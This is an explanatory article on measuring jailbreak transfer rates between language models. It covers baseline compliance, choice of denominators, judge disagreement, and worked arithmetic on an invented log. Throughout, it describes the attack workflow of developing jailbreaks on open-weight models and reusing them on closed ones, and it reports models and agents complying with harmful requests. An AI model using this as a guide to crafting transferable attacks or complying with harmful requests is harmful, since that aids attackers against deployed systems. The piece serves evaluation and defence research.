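# Baseline compliance and denominators in jailbreak transfer rates

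## What a transfer rate counts, with one set of results worked through

A jailbreak transfer rate measures how often attack prompts made against one language model also work on another. This matters because someone can take their time finding attacks on a model that is free to download, then try the ones that worked on a commercial model they can reach only through a chat window or a paid interface. Researchers compute the rate in many ways, and the same set of results can give anything from 12.5 to 54 percent, depending on the choice of numerator and denominator.

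### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

Developers train chat models to turn down some requests, such as a request for help building a phishing website. A model *refuses* when it declines a request and *complies* when it supplies what the user asked for. Tests of this training start from a list of requests that a model should refuse. Each item on the list is a *behavior*, a plain, unmodified request for one harmful thing. An *attack prompt* is a version of that request modified to get past the refusal. In the literature, *jailbreak* can mean either any such attempt or only a successful one.

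Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition of a successful jailbreak in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses. An attacker transforms a harmful request that a safety-trained model would normally refuse, and the attempt succeeds if the model's response to the transformed request fulfils the intent of the original. The refusal condition matters for counting because the transformation hasn't bypassed anything if the model would have answered the plain request anyway.

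*Baseline compliance* is the share of unmodified requests that the target complies with, and it can be above zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), Vicuna-7B, an older open model, complied with 12 of 50 unmodified requests, according to one method of judging.

The *judge* is the person, rule or other model that decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance. It is usually software, because there are too many responses for people to label. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten responses from each of 20 models to each of 10,329 attack prompts, or about two million responses in total.

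Results differ from one judge to another, sometimes widely. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three models and scored the responses in three ways. Their keyword rule counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Their classifier, a small model trained on human preferences, gives each response a risk score. Their third judge is a large language model that uses written criteria called StrongREJECT to rate whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

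On one family of translation-based attacks, the keyword rule counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the large model 4 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 responses that a scoring model had picked out for one target. In 31 of them, the target had only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but the response gives an attacker nothing. The three procedures also chose differently among several candidate responses, so the judges may not account for the whole gap.

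The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, but papers use different denominators. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of attack prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues divide by the number of behaviors and count a behavior as broken if any response collected for it is judged successful. The choice can change the rate a lot. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried three variants of one attack on 100 behaviors. The best single variant broke 69% of them, and at least one of the three broke 88%.

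### Source, target and the reason for measuring transfer

In a transfer test, someone finds or tunes an attack prompt on one model, the *source model*, and then tries it unchanged on another, the *target model*.

People measure transfer because attackers often cannot develop their attacks on the target itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of a system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may at best be able to send inputs and read outputs. Some strong attacks require full knowledge, but a black-box attacker can still use them by working on a substitute. In the typical case NIST describes, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge, and then uses the resulting attack on the real target.

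With language models, the attacker can often skip the training because many models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and inspect their parameters. Angell and colleagues warn that a malicious user can prepare an exploit on an open-weight model and immediately apply it to a closed one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, that the cost of breaking a current frontier model varied by more than a hundredfold between models, so a person whom one model refuses may try another.

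Defenders can use transfer too. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, note that attackers can prepare transferable prompts without interacting with the target. If prompts made for a large model also work on a small one, an operator can run incoming prompts through the small model first and check its draft responses for harmful content. Other researchers study agreement between models to learn where a weakness comes from. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models to see whether the prompts that break a model depend on its training data or on the particular training run.

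These purposes call for different figures. An attacker with a set of prompts wants to know how many will work. An operator who puts a small model in front of a large one wants to know how often both fail on the same prompt, and a researcher looking for a shared flaw wants to know whether failure on one model predicts failure on the other.

### A rate as an estimate of something

A success rate describes the prompts, responses and verdicts of one test. Readers usually draw wider conclusions from it, such as that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to examine when those conclusions follow.

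In their account, an observed rate is an *estimate* of a probability in a larger population. That probability, the *estimand*, is the chance that a harmful request drawn from a stated distribution and attacked under stated conditions gets a response that meets a stated standard of harm. Comparing two rates therefore means comparing two estimands, with the rates as evidence. They compare this to a drug trial that reports survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

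They find the same mismatch in published work on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it passed the judge. For the rival method, they drew one response per request.

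If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 98%. So a request that the model answers harmfully one time in a hundred would almost always count as a success by the first way of counting, but rarely by the second. The method with the 89% rate may still be better, but we can't tell by comparing the two rates because they estimate different things.

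Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement *conceptual coherence*: it must make sense to compare the two estimands at all. They add another, *measurement validity*, which is about whether the rates measure their estimands accurately. The judge is the main threat there. Write α for the true share of harmful responses, TPR for the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless ones that it wrongly passes. On average the measured rate will be

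TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one of their examples, two systems are equally unsafe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The judge would produce these rates if it correctly flagged 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't make the measured rates comparable. When a transfer rate counts only prompts that succeeded on the source, judge errors can affect it twice, because the verdicts on the source's responses determine the denominator and the verdicts on the target's responses determine the numerator.

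A definition has to specify more when it covers transfer. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack method builds its modifications using one system (L₀), a set of requests and a judge, and a test then measures success on a system L. They call this a direct attack when L₀ and L are the same and a transfer attack when they differ. They also use "transfer" for trying an attack on requests that weren't used to tune it, so it is worth checking which meaning applies in a given paper. Here the word always refers to a change of model.

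The definition of a transfer rate should also include the number of responses sampled per prompt. Angell and colleagues sample ten and use the highest score, so a prompt succeeds if any of the ten responses scores high enough. Chang and colleagues sample 20 and record the share that are not refusals, leaving out incoherent ones. If each response has an independent one in ten chance of success, a prompt succeeds 65% of the time under the best-of-ten rule and scores 10% on average under the averaging rule.

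A transfer rate also needs a rule for which prompts or behaviors enter the denominator. Published figures differ in this rule, and the differences are easy to miss. A worked example shows how much they can change the rate.

### An invented log of results

Suppose testers have 100 behaviors and four attack prompts for each, 400 attack prompts in all. They send each attack prompt once to the source model and once to the target model. They also send the target 100 plain requests, one for each behavior. A judge that makes no mistakes labels every response a success or a failure.

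The target complies with the plain requests for 20 behaviors (group A) and refuses those for the other 80 (group B). The numbers are made up, and chosen so that the different figures have different values.

| | Group A (target complies when asked plainly) | Group B (target refuses when asked plainly) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Attack prompts | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Prompts that succeed on the source | 60 | 140 | 200 |
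| Of these, prompts that also succeed on the target | 54 | 42 | 96 |
| Prompts that fail on the source | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Of these, prompts that succeed on the target | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| All prompts that succeed on the target | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Behaviors with at least one success on the target | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Behaviors with at least one success on the source | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Behaviors with at least one prompt that succeeds on both | 20 | 18 | 38 |

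This log has N = 400 attack prompts. Of these, S = 200 succeed on the source, T = 130 succeed on the target, and J = 96 succeed on both. Baseline compliance is b = 20%.

### The figures, one at a time

The *raw transfer rate* is T/N. It doesn't account for how the prompts performed on the source or how the target answers plain requests. Group A has 70 successes and group B has 60, so the rate is 130/400, or 32.5%.

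The *joint rate* uses the same denominator but counts only prompts that succeeded on both models. It is J/N, or 96/400, which is 24%. It excludes the 34 prompts that failed on the source but worked on the target. Those prompts are 8.5% of the 400, which is the difference between 32.5% and 24%.

Now change the denominator instead. The *conditional transfer rate* is J/S: of the prompts that worked on the source, the share that also work on the target. With 96 out of 200 it is 48%, double the joint rate, and the numerator has not moved. The two are tied together by the source model's own success rate, S/N, which is 50% here:

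joint rate = source success rate × conditional transfer rate, or 24% = 50% × 48%.

The joint rate can therefore never exceed the conditional rate or the raw rate. The conditional rate can be higher or lower than the raw rate, and the two would be equal if success on the target were independent of success on the source. Here, prompts that worked on the source succeed on the target 48% of the time, compared with 17% (34 of 200) for prompts that failed on the source, so success on the source helps predict success on the target.

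Some of that link comes from the mix of behaviors. Group A, the behaviors the target would have carried out when asked plainly, contains a fifth of all behaviors but accounts for more than half of the joint successes (54 of 96).

One way to allow for that is to calculate *uplift*, the raw transfer rate minus baseline compliance, which is T/N − b, or 32.5 − 20 = 12.5 percentage points. The subtraction mixes a rate over prompts with a rate over behaviors, which is harmless here because every behavior has four prompts. Counts give the same result. If each attack prompt had the same outcome as its plain request, the 80 prompts in group A would succeed and the 320 in group B would fail. The log has 130 successes, 50 more than those 80, and 50/400 is 12.5%.

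If a target already complies with 20% of plain requests, uplift can be at most 80 points. *Rescaled uplift* divides the observed uplift by this maximum: (T/N − b)/(1 − b). Here that is 12.5/80, or 15.6%, which in counts is 50/320.

The *refused-only rate* is a similar measure that excludes group A. Of the 320 attack prompts for behaviors that the target refuses when asked plainly, 60 succeed, so the rate is 60/320, or 18.75%. Rescaled uplift has the same denominator, but its numerator is 50.

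The missing ten are in group A. The target would have complied with all 20 of those behaviors without an attack, but only 70 of their 80 attack prompts succeed, so the other ten turned compliance into failure. Uplift subtracts those ten losses from the 60 gains in group B, while the refused-only rate leaves them out. There is some dispute over whether to remove the baseline and which of these methods to use.

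If we apply both restrictions, counting only behaviors that the target refuses and only prompts that succeeded on the source, 140 prompts remain, and 42 of them (30%) succeed on the target. The conditional rate over all behaviors is 48%, which is the average of this 30% and group A's 90% (54 of 60), weighted by each group's source successes. Selecting on source success increases group A's weight, because the group has 20% of all the prompts but 30% of those that worked on the source.

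The figures so far have counted prompts. The *any-prompt rate* is the share of behaviors for which at least one attack prompt succeeds. On the target, the same 130 successful prompts cover all 20 behaviors in group A and 24 in group B, so the rate is 44/100, or 44%. Readers need to know that each behavior had four attempts to interpret this figure, because extra attempts can raise it but never lower it.

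This count can also be made conditional on success on the source model. At least one prompt succeeds on the source for 70 behaviors, and for 38 of those (54%), one of the same prompts also succeeds on the target. A behavior does not count if one prompt succeeds on the source and only a different prompt succeeds on the target.

The *behavior-averaged rate* is the mean of the behaviors' individual success rates. In this log it equals the raw rate, 32.5%, because every behavior has the same number of prompts. The two rates can differ when the number of prompts varies between behaviors.

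| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline compliance | 20 plain requests answered | 100 plain requests | 20% | How often does the target comply with no attack at all? |
| Raw transfer rate | 130 prompts that succeed on the target | 400 prompts tried | 32.5% | If someone tries the whole set on the target, what share works? |
| Joint rate | 96 prompts that succeed on both | 400 prompts tried | 24% | What share of the whole set works on both models? |
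| Conditional transfer rate | 96 prompts that succeed on both | 200 prompts that succeed on the source | 48% | Given that a prompt worked on the source, how often does it work on the target? |
| Uplift | 50 successes beyond the 80 expected from baseline compliance | 400 prompts tried | 12.5 points | How much more often does the target comply under attack than when asked plainly? |
| Rescaled uplift | The same 50 | 320, the 80% of prompts left after the baseline | 15.6% | What share of the possible increase did the attacks achieve? |
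| Refused-only rate | 60 prompts that succeed on the target in group B | 320 prompts in group B | 18.75% | Where the target refuses the plain request, how often does an attack prompt work? |
| Refused-only and conditional | 42 prompts that succeed on both in group B | 140 prompts in group B that succeed on the source | 30% | Where the target refuses the plain request, how often does a prompt that worked on the source also work on the target? |
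| Any-prompt rate | 44 behaviors with a success on the target | 100 behaviors | 44% | For what share of behaviors does at least one of four prompts work on the target? |
| Any-prompt rate, conditional on the source | 38 behaviors with a prompt that succeeds on both | 70 behaviors with a success on the source | 54% | Where some prompt broke the source, how often does such a prompt also break the target? |

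Two rates can also be equal but measure different things. Within group B, at least one prompt succeeds on the target for 24 of the 80 behaviors, which is 30%, the same as the 42 out of 140 above. The first rate is a share of behaviors, whatever happened on the source, while the second is a share of prompts that had already worked on the source, so there is no reason to expect them to match in another test.

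### Where published definitions fall

Different papers use the word "transferability" for different rows of this table. Xu and colleagues define cross-model transferability as the raw rate, which is the number of prompts that succeed on the target divided by the number of all prompts made for the source. On the invented log, that is 32.5%. Their formula has no term for the plain request, so it counts the 70 successes in group A, although their definition of a jailbreak starts from a request that the model would normally refuse.

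They also define a *transfer ratio*, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. Here it is 32.5/50, or 0.65. In counts, this is T/S, or 130/200. The denominator is the same as for the conditional transfer rate, but the numerator includes the 34 prompts that never worked on the source, so the ratio does not mean that 65% of the attacks carried over. Including such prompts also means that the ratio, unlike a conditional rate, can exceed 1, as Xu and colleagues note.

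Cai and colleagues call a prompt transferable only if it produces harmful output on both models, and their transferability rate averages that joint outcome. Their definition gives 24% for the invented log. Unlike the log, their experiments take one response from the large source model and up to 35 from the small target, then average over the target's responses, so a prompt can count as partly transferable.

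Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak transferable if success on the source implies success on the target. The 48% is the natural rate for this conditional definition, but they mostly report a different kind of statistic. They score each prompt by its average strength on the source and measure how well the scores separate prompts that work on the target from prompts that fail there. The statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target has a higher source score than a randomly chosen prompt that fails there, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that the source scores carry no information. If the score is simply success or failure on the source, the statistic is 0.68 for the invented log.

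In one comparison, Chang and colleagues also select prompts by their success on the source model, but they rank the prompts by how often they break it and keep the top tenth, 322 prompts. They then divide the target model's average non-refusal rate on those prompts by the source model's. A prompt can get into the top tenth by luck, so they choose the prompts using half of the source model's responses and score that model on the other half. For two models trained on the same data in separate runs, the ratio is 0.931. This kind of ratio can't be calculated from the invented log, which has only one response from each model to each prompt.

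## Measuring how the target answers the unmodified request

To calculate uplift, rescaled uplift or the refused-only rate, testers also need a baseline run, in which they send the target the plain requests and count how many it answers. The count was 20 out of 100 in the invented log, but in a real test it depends on how the testers set up the run. The baseline run should therefore match the attack run in everything except the wording of the request.

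MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses this design in its jailbreak benchmark. Testers send a model the unmodified requests, then attack versions of the same requests, and evaluate both sets of responses the same way. The evaluator model receives the original request each time, which helps it label the response correctly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models this way on 264 requests. On average, 11.08% of responses to the unmodified requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses to the attack prompts.

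### What the two runs should share

The runs with and without the attack should use the same behaviors, target version, system prompt, reasoning setting, sampling settings, judge and number of attempts. If any of these differs, the gap between the two rates reflects that difference as well as the attack.

Measuring the baseline and the attack on different behaviors can badly distort the gap between them, because baselines vary widely by topic. In the MLCommons results, the baseline was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, violent crimes rose to 16.67%, an uplift of 15.1 points. Subtracting the overall baseline of 11.08% instead would give an uplift of 5.6 points. The topic baselines are also rough, because each comes from only 24 requests and eight models, so 1.56% corresponds to 3 unsafe responses out of 192.

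When a company hosts the target model, testers have difficulty holding the version fixed, because the company can change the model without changing its name. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models tested in August 2026. Eight of the names did not point to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the test will measure whatever version the provider is running by then. The same problem arises within a single study if testers run the attack in August and the baseline in October, since the model may have changed in between.

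A hosted target also includes any filters around the model. Timm and colleagues sent 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks to four hosted models. The provider's interface rejected every request to Claude Fable 5 before the model generated anything, and it rejected at least 80% of the biological requests for each of the four models. A baseline measured through such an interface shouldn't be used as the baseline for an attack run on the model without the filters.

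Testers also need one rule for counting blocked requests. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 plain requests and the model answers 15 of the other 60. Baseline compliance is 15% if blocks count as refusals, but 25% if the testers drop them as errors. The August 2026 test counted them as refusals, which makes sense if the target is the whole service, including the filter.

The *system prompt* contains standing instructions given to the model before the user's message. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), adding a safety system prompt to a Qwen3.5 model cut its average compliance with altered harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%. If that prompt were used with only the unmodified requests or only the altered ones, the 6.4-point difference would look like an effect of the attack, or hide part of one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) helps explain the shift.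 With the user's request held fixed, different system prompts mostly changed how readily a model refused, and had less effect on how well it told safe requests from unsafe ones.

Using one system prompt for every model makes the models easier to compare, but the measured rates apply only to that prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests refusals on biology questions, gave all 19 models the instruction "Answer the user's question as completely as possible." A model might refuse more often with a different instruction or none.

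The reasoning setting controls whether, and for how long, a model works through a problem before it answers. It can greatly affect agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *SEAM* (2026), agents operating a computer carried out a harmful action on 70.9–91.6% of tasks without reasoning and on 17.5–51.9% with it, depending on the model. The hazard appeared on the screen and not in the user's request, so these rates aren't baseline compliance in the sense used here. But the difference between them is a good reason not to compare a baseline measured with reasoning off to an attack run with it on.

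Judges also disagree about responses to plain requests. For Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found a baseline of 12 out of 50 using the large model as judge, compared with 15 using the keyword rule and 2 using the classifier. The baseline also depends on whether partial answers count as compliance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 5.9% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B to harmful requests complied fully and another 10.9% complied in part, so the baseline is 5.9% if partial answers are excluded and 16.8% if they are included.

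### As many attempts as the attack

Many papers give the attack dozens of attempts per request and the baseline only one. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models and counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. Their baseline was the share of 160 plain requests that the model answered in one attempt. That share was 0.31 for Llama 2 7B.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on that model with 50 responses to each plain request, counting a request as answered if any response passed the judge. The baseline rose to 0.83. The best attack in the original study had reached 0.88 on the same model, so its uplift would be 57 points over the single-attempt baseline but only 5 points over the repeated one. The second figure is rough because the two studies used different judges and the repeated baseline used a *temperature* of 2.0, an unusually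 high setting for how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Still, the experiment establishes that the baseline needs as many attempts as the attack.

Sampling repeatedly also raises the measured baseline at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in their software, and asked Llama 2 7B the same 50 plain requests 100 times each. With one response per request, their large-model judge had counted no successes. With 100, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, and the keyword rule did so for all of them. Some of those responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. After reading the responses themselves, the researchers informally estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one success. They recommend reporting two baselines, one with a single attempt and one with the attack's own settings and number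 of responses.

An average over single responses can hide this effect. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 49 responses to each of 100 plain requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature.

Both can happen because the same average can come from very different sets of requests. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. The share of requests answered at least once is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 50. If the model instead answers every request one time in five, that share is still 20% on average after one attempt, but almost 100% after 50 independent attempts. Higher temperatures moved the Llama models away from the first pattern, because many requests that had almost no chance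 of success gained a small chance.

How a study counts responses determines which settings matter most. If it reports the average over all responses, extra attempts mainly reduce noise, and the sampling settings may matter little. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), for example, GPT-5 refused 77.9% of harmful agent tasks when it always picked the most likely next word and 76.3% when it sampled at random. If the study instead counts a request as answered when any response succeeds, both the sampling settings and the number of attempts can change the baseline a lot.

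### Why a baseline can be high

Even with matched settings, a high baseline has two possible explanations. The model may be permissive, or the "harmful" requests may not be harmful.

The requests of Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies, illustrate the second explanation. Single-attempt baselines ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including adult content. The adult category included requests that the companies' policies don't forbid answering under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

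They then checked the ten "political activities" requests against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help build a lobbying system, and a model can say yes without building anything. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. With requests like these, that success rate is weak evidence that the attacks got past the ban.

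Asking the target to classify each request is one way to separate the two explanations. Timm and colleagues asked their four models whether a responsible assistant should refuse each of the 360 requests. Grok 4.5 labeled 359 of them harmful, but it had answered 15 when asked plainly, with ten attempts per request. It therefore answered at least 14 requests that it also classified as harmful, which points to a permissive model rather than harmless requests. However, the researchers counted a blocked or refused classification as a "harmful" label, so the result for a model behind a strict filter may reflect only the filter.

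A low baseline can also mislead. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post based on the paper *Intent Laundering* (2026), reports that safety datasets overuse wording that triggers refusals and contain many near-copies of the same request. A model may then refuse because of a few conspicuous words, and the near-copies cause that refusal to be counted many times.

The results of Timm and colleagues fit this concern. Half of their requests made the harmful purpose obvious, and the other half asked for specific technical information without stating a purpose. The four models complied in 17 of 720 model-request pairs for the technical requests and in none of the 720 for the requests with an obvious purpose. The two halves also differed in technical depth, so the wording may not be the only cause.

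### Baselines of recent models

Current models had low but unequal baselines on the 360 requests of Timm and colleagues. A request counted as answered if at least one of ten responses passed all three automated checks. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen, or 4.2%. Seven of Grok's fifteen were among the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats, so its baseline on those was 19%, which an average over all topics would hide.

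A 2026 test of 23 models found more compliance. Several Gemini, Grok and Kimi models answered a non-trivial share of its 179 unmodified requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of them (8.4%) but none under the attack, so its uplift was −8.4 points.

That test counted a response only if a judge model gave it the highest possible score for being specific and convincing, but such a score doesn't show that the information was dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced almost all of its 15 answers as well-documented public knowledge and refused to give anything more operational. Those answers may reflect what its developer chose to allow, and a different judge might not call them harmful.

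Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) also gave more unsafe responses to plain requests than to attack prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge may have misread the responses. Their data aren't enough to determine which of these happened.

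Agents often have much higher baselines. AgentHarm is a set of harmful multi-step tasks that a model must carry out with simulated tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 48–55% of the tasks with no attack and 73% with one. The attack therefore added only 18 to 25 of the 73 points.

Newer models' harm scores vary widely on the same tasks, even without an attack. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports average no-attack scores of 51.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 38.9% for DeepSeek 3.2, 10.1% for GPT 5.2 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. A harm score differs from the share of tasks a model agrees to do, so these baselines are comparable only with attack runs that also use harm scores.

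The test environment can change an agent's baseline even when the model stays the same. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, GPT-5 refused about 78% of harmful tasks in a realistic scenario and 91% in an idealized one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares six models in two kinds of agent test. Harmful compliance was between 0% and 7.3% when each model had to continue a fixed record that had already reached an unsafe decision, and between 14.5% and 47.0% when another model played an auditor and interacted with the agent. The interactive rates can't serve as a baseline because that test goes beyond sending a plain request, and the fixed-record rates can't be subtracted from them as a baseline.

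Agents can also have low baseline compliance because they fail at the task. In *SEAM*, GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but it ran out of steps in 93% of them. The test pairs each harmful task with a matching harmless one, so readers can check whether a model is able to do this kind of work and avoid mistaking failure for refusal.

### Choosing the requests

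Some researchers try to ensure in advance that their requests are harmful by using only ones that everyone would want a model to refuse. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) published 179 such requests in *ClearHarm*, which the 23-model test later used. They had found that older sets included requests for medical advice and extreme political opinions, which some developers allow, and many *dual-use* requests, where someone with a legitimate purpose might want much the same information. Rewording a dual-use request can make it acceptable to answer, and the rewording then looks like a successful attack. For *ClearHarm*, they had a language model propose requests about weapons and malicious code that are useful only for causing harm.

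Timm and colleagues also had two experts review their 180 technical requests. The experts rated whether each request made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its content. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where harmful procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones. In the 23-model test, some models still answered part of a set chosen for unambiguous harm. Such a set also covers only a few extreme topics, so its baseline doesn't measure how often models answer requests involving fraud or harassment.

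A written policy can cover more cases, but testers have to apply it to each request, not just to its category. Chu and colleagues took their categories from real policies and still included requests that those policies allow. Policies also change, and OpenAI has revised its own several times since that study first appeared, so a baseline that depends on a policy should include the policy's date.

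Another option is to screen the requests on one or more models and keep only those the models refuse. If testers screen on the target itself with one response per request, the baseline in that run is zero by construction, but it may not stay at zero when the requests are sent again. In *The Instability of Safety*, 32% of 876 harmful requests got different verdicts from Llama 3.1 8B across 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A request that the model answers one time in ten has a 90% chance of being refused in a single screening, but would probably get an answer if the baseline run allowed ten attempts.

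Screening requests on one model also changes how other models compare with it. Suppose models A and B each answer 10 of 100 plain requests, including five that both answer. If testers remove the ten that A answers, A's baseline falls to 0 out of 90, while B still answers 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. B now looks more permissive than A, though their baselines were equal on the full set. In a transfer test, a set screened on the source model may still contain requests that the target answers when asked plainly, so the target needs its own baseline run.

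In the MLCommons screening, Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 candidate requests to 12 models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely, as evidence that the request could produce harmful content. From these they favored the requests that most models had handled safely, and human reviewers made the final choice. Every selected request had therefore drawn unsafe responses from at least 2 of the 12 screening models, or 16.7%. The 11.08% baseline on the eight tested models reflects this selection as well as the models' behavior, so it doesn't estimate how often they answer harmful requests in general.

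Testers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the full set of requests and recording how each target answers each plain request, along with the number of attempts. Every target then faces the same requests, and anyone can later exclude those that a particular target answers without a jailbreak.

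## Removing baseline compliance from the figure

After a matched baseline run, testers know how the target responded to each plain request and to the attack prompts made from it. They can report the raw transfer rate, subtract the baseline compliance rate to get the uplift, count only the behaviors the target refused when asked plainly, or divide the uplift by the baseline refusal rate. They can calculate all four figures from one small table.

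We can build it from the invented log by keeping one of the four attack prompts for each behavior. Each of the 100 behaviors then has one outcome without the attack and one with it. Suppose the target complied with 32 of these attack prompts, split as follows.

| | Complies under attack | Refuses under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies when asked plainly | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Refuses when asked plainly | 15 | 65 | 80 |
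| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The attack turned refusal into compliance for 15 behaviors, which are *gains*. For 3 behaviors it turned compliance into refusal, and these are *losses*.

| Option | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer rate | all successes under attack / all behaviors | 32/100 = 32% |
| Uplift | (gains − losses) / all behaviors | 12/100 = 12 points |
| Refused-only rate | gains / behaviors refused when asked plainly | 15/80 = 18.75% |
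| Rescaled uplift | (gains − losses) / behaviors refused when asked plainly | 12/80 = 15% |

### Leaving the rate raw

The raw rate needs no baseline run, and it is the right figure for an operator who only wants to know how the target handles a known set of attack prompts.

The raw transfer rate misleads readers who credit all of it to the attack. Suppose testers try the same attack prompts on two targets. Target X complies with 40% of plain requests and 42% of attack prompts, while target Y complies with 2% and 22%. The attack barely changed X's compliance and made Y eleven times as likely to comply, yet the raw rate is almost twice as high for X.

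Removing the baseline can hide how dangerous a model is. An uplift of 2 points sounds reassuring, but X answers 40% of harmful requests without any attack. The raw rate measures the risk, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon doesn't care whether the attack was needed to get them. But the raw rate describes the model rather than the attack, so X's 42% is evidence that X is unsafe and almost no evidence that the attack transfers.

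The raw rate can also understate an attacker's chances, because an attacker can ask plainly first and use the attack prompt only after a refusal. In the table above, this gets answers for 35 behaviors (20 answered when asked plainly, plus the 15 gains), compared with 32 for the attack prompts alone. Testers can calculate this total of baseline compliance plus gains only if they ran the baseline.

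*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and avoids presenting its scores as an assessment of risk. It points out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so one could argue that any number of harmful responses above zero carries nearly the same risk. On that view, neither the raw rate nor the uplift measures risk well, and the number of behaviors for which at least one attack succeeded is a better measure.

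### Subtracting the baseline

Some transfer studies call uplift ΔASR, the change in attack success rate. Anyone can calculate it from two published percentages, and a prompt that does nothing gets an uplift of about zero, as it should.

Uplift is gains minus losses, so very different results can have the same uplift. The attack in the table has 15 gains and 3 losses. Another attack on the same target could have 32 gains and lose all 20 behaviors that the target answers when asked plainly. Its uplift would also be 12 points, but an attacker who asks plainly first would get 32 extra answers from this second attack and only 15 from the first. Losses can also outnumber gains, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 in the 23-model test.

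The ceiling on uplift also distorts comparisons between targets. An attack that broke every refusal would have an uplift of at most 60 points on X and 98 on Y, so it would seem to transfer better to Y.

To test whether an uplift could be due to chance, testers should use the pairing in the table. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the behaviors whose outcome changed. If the attack had no effect, a changed behavior would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The test statistic is

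(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses),

which here is 12²/18 = 8.0. A value this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tests. With so few changed behaviors, the exact version of the test is safer. It asks how often 18 fair coin flips would split 15 to 3 or more unevenly, and the answer is about once in 130.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point uplift is about 4 to 20 points. If testers treated the two runs as separate samples, the interval would widen to about 0 to 24 points, and they might conclude that the attack had no clear effect.

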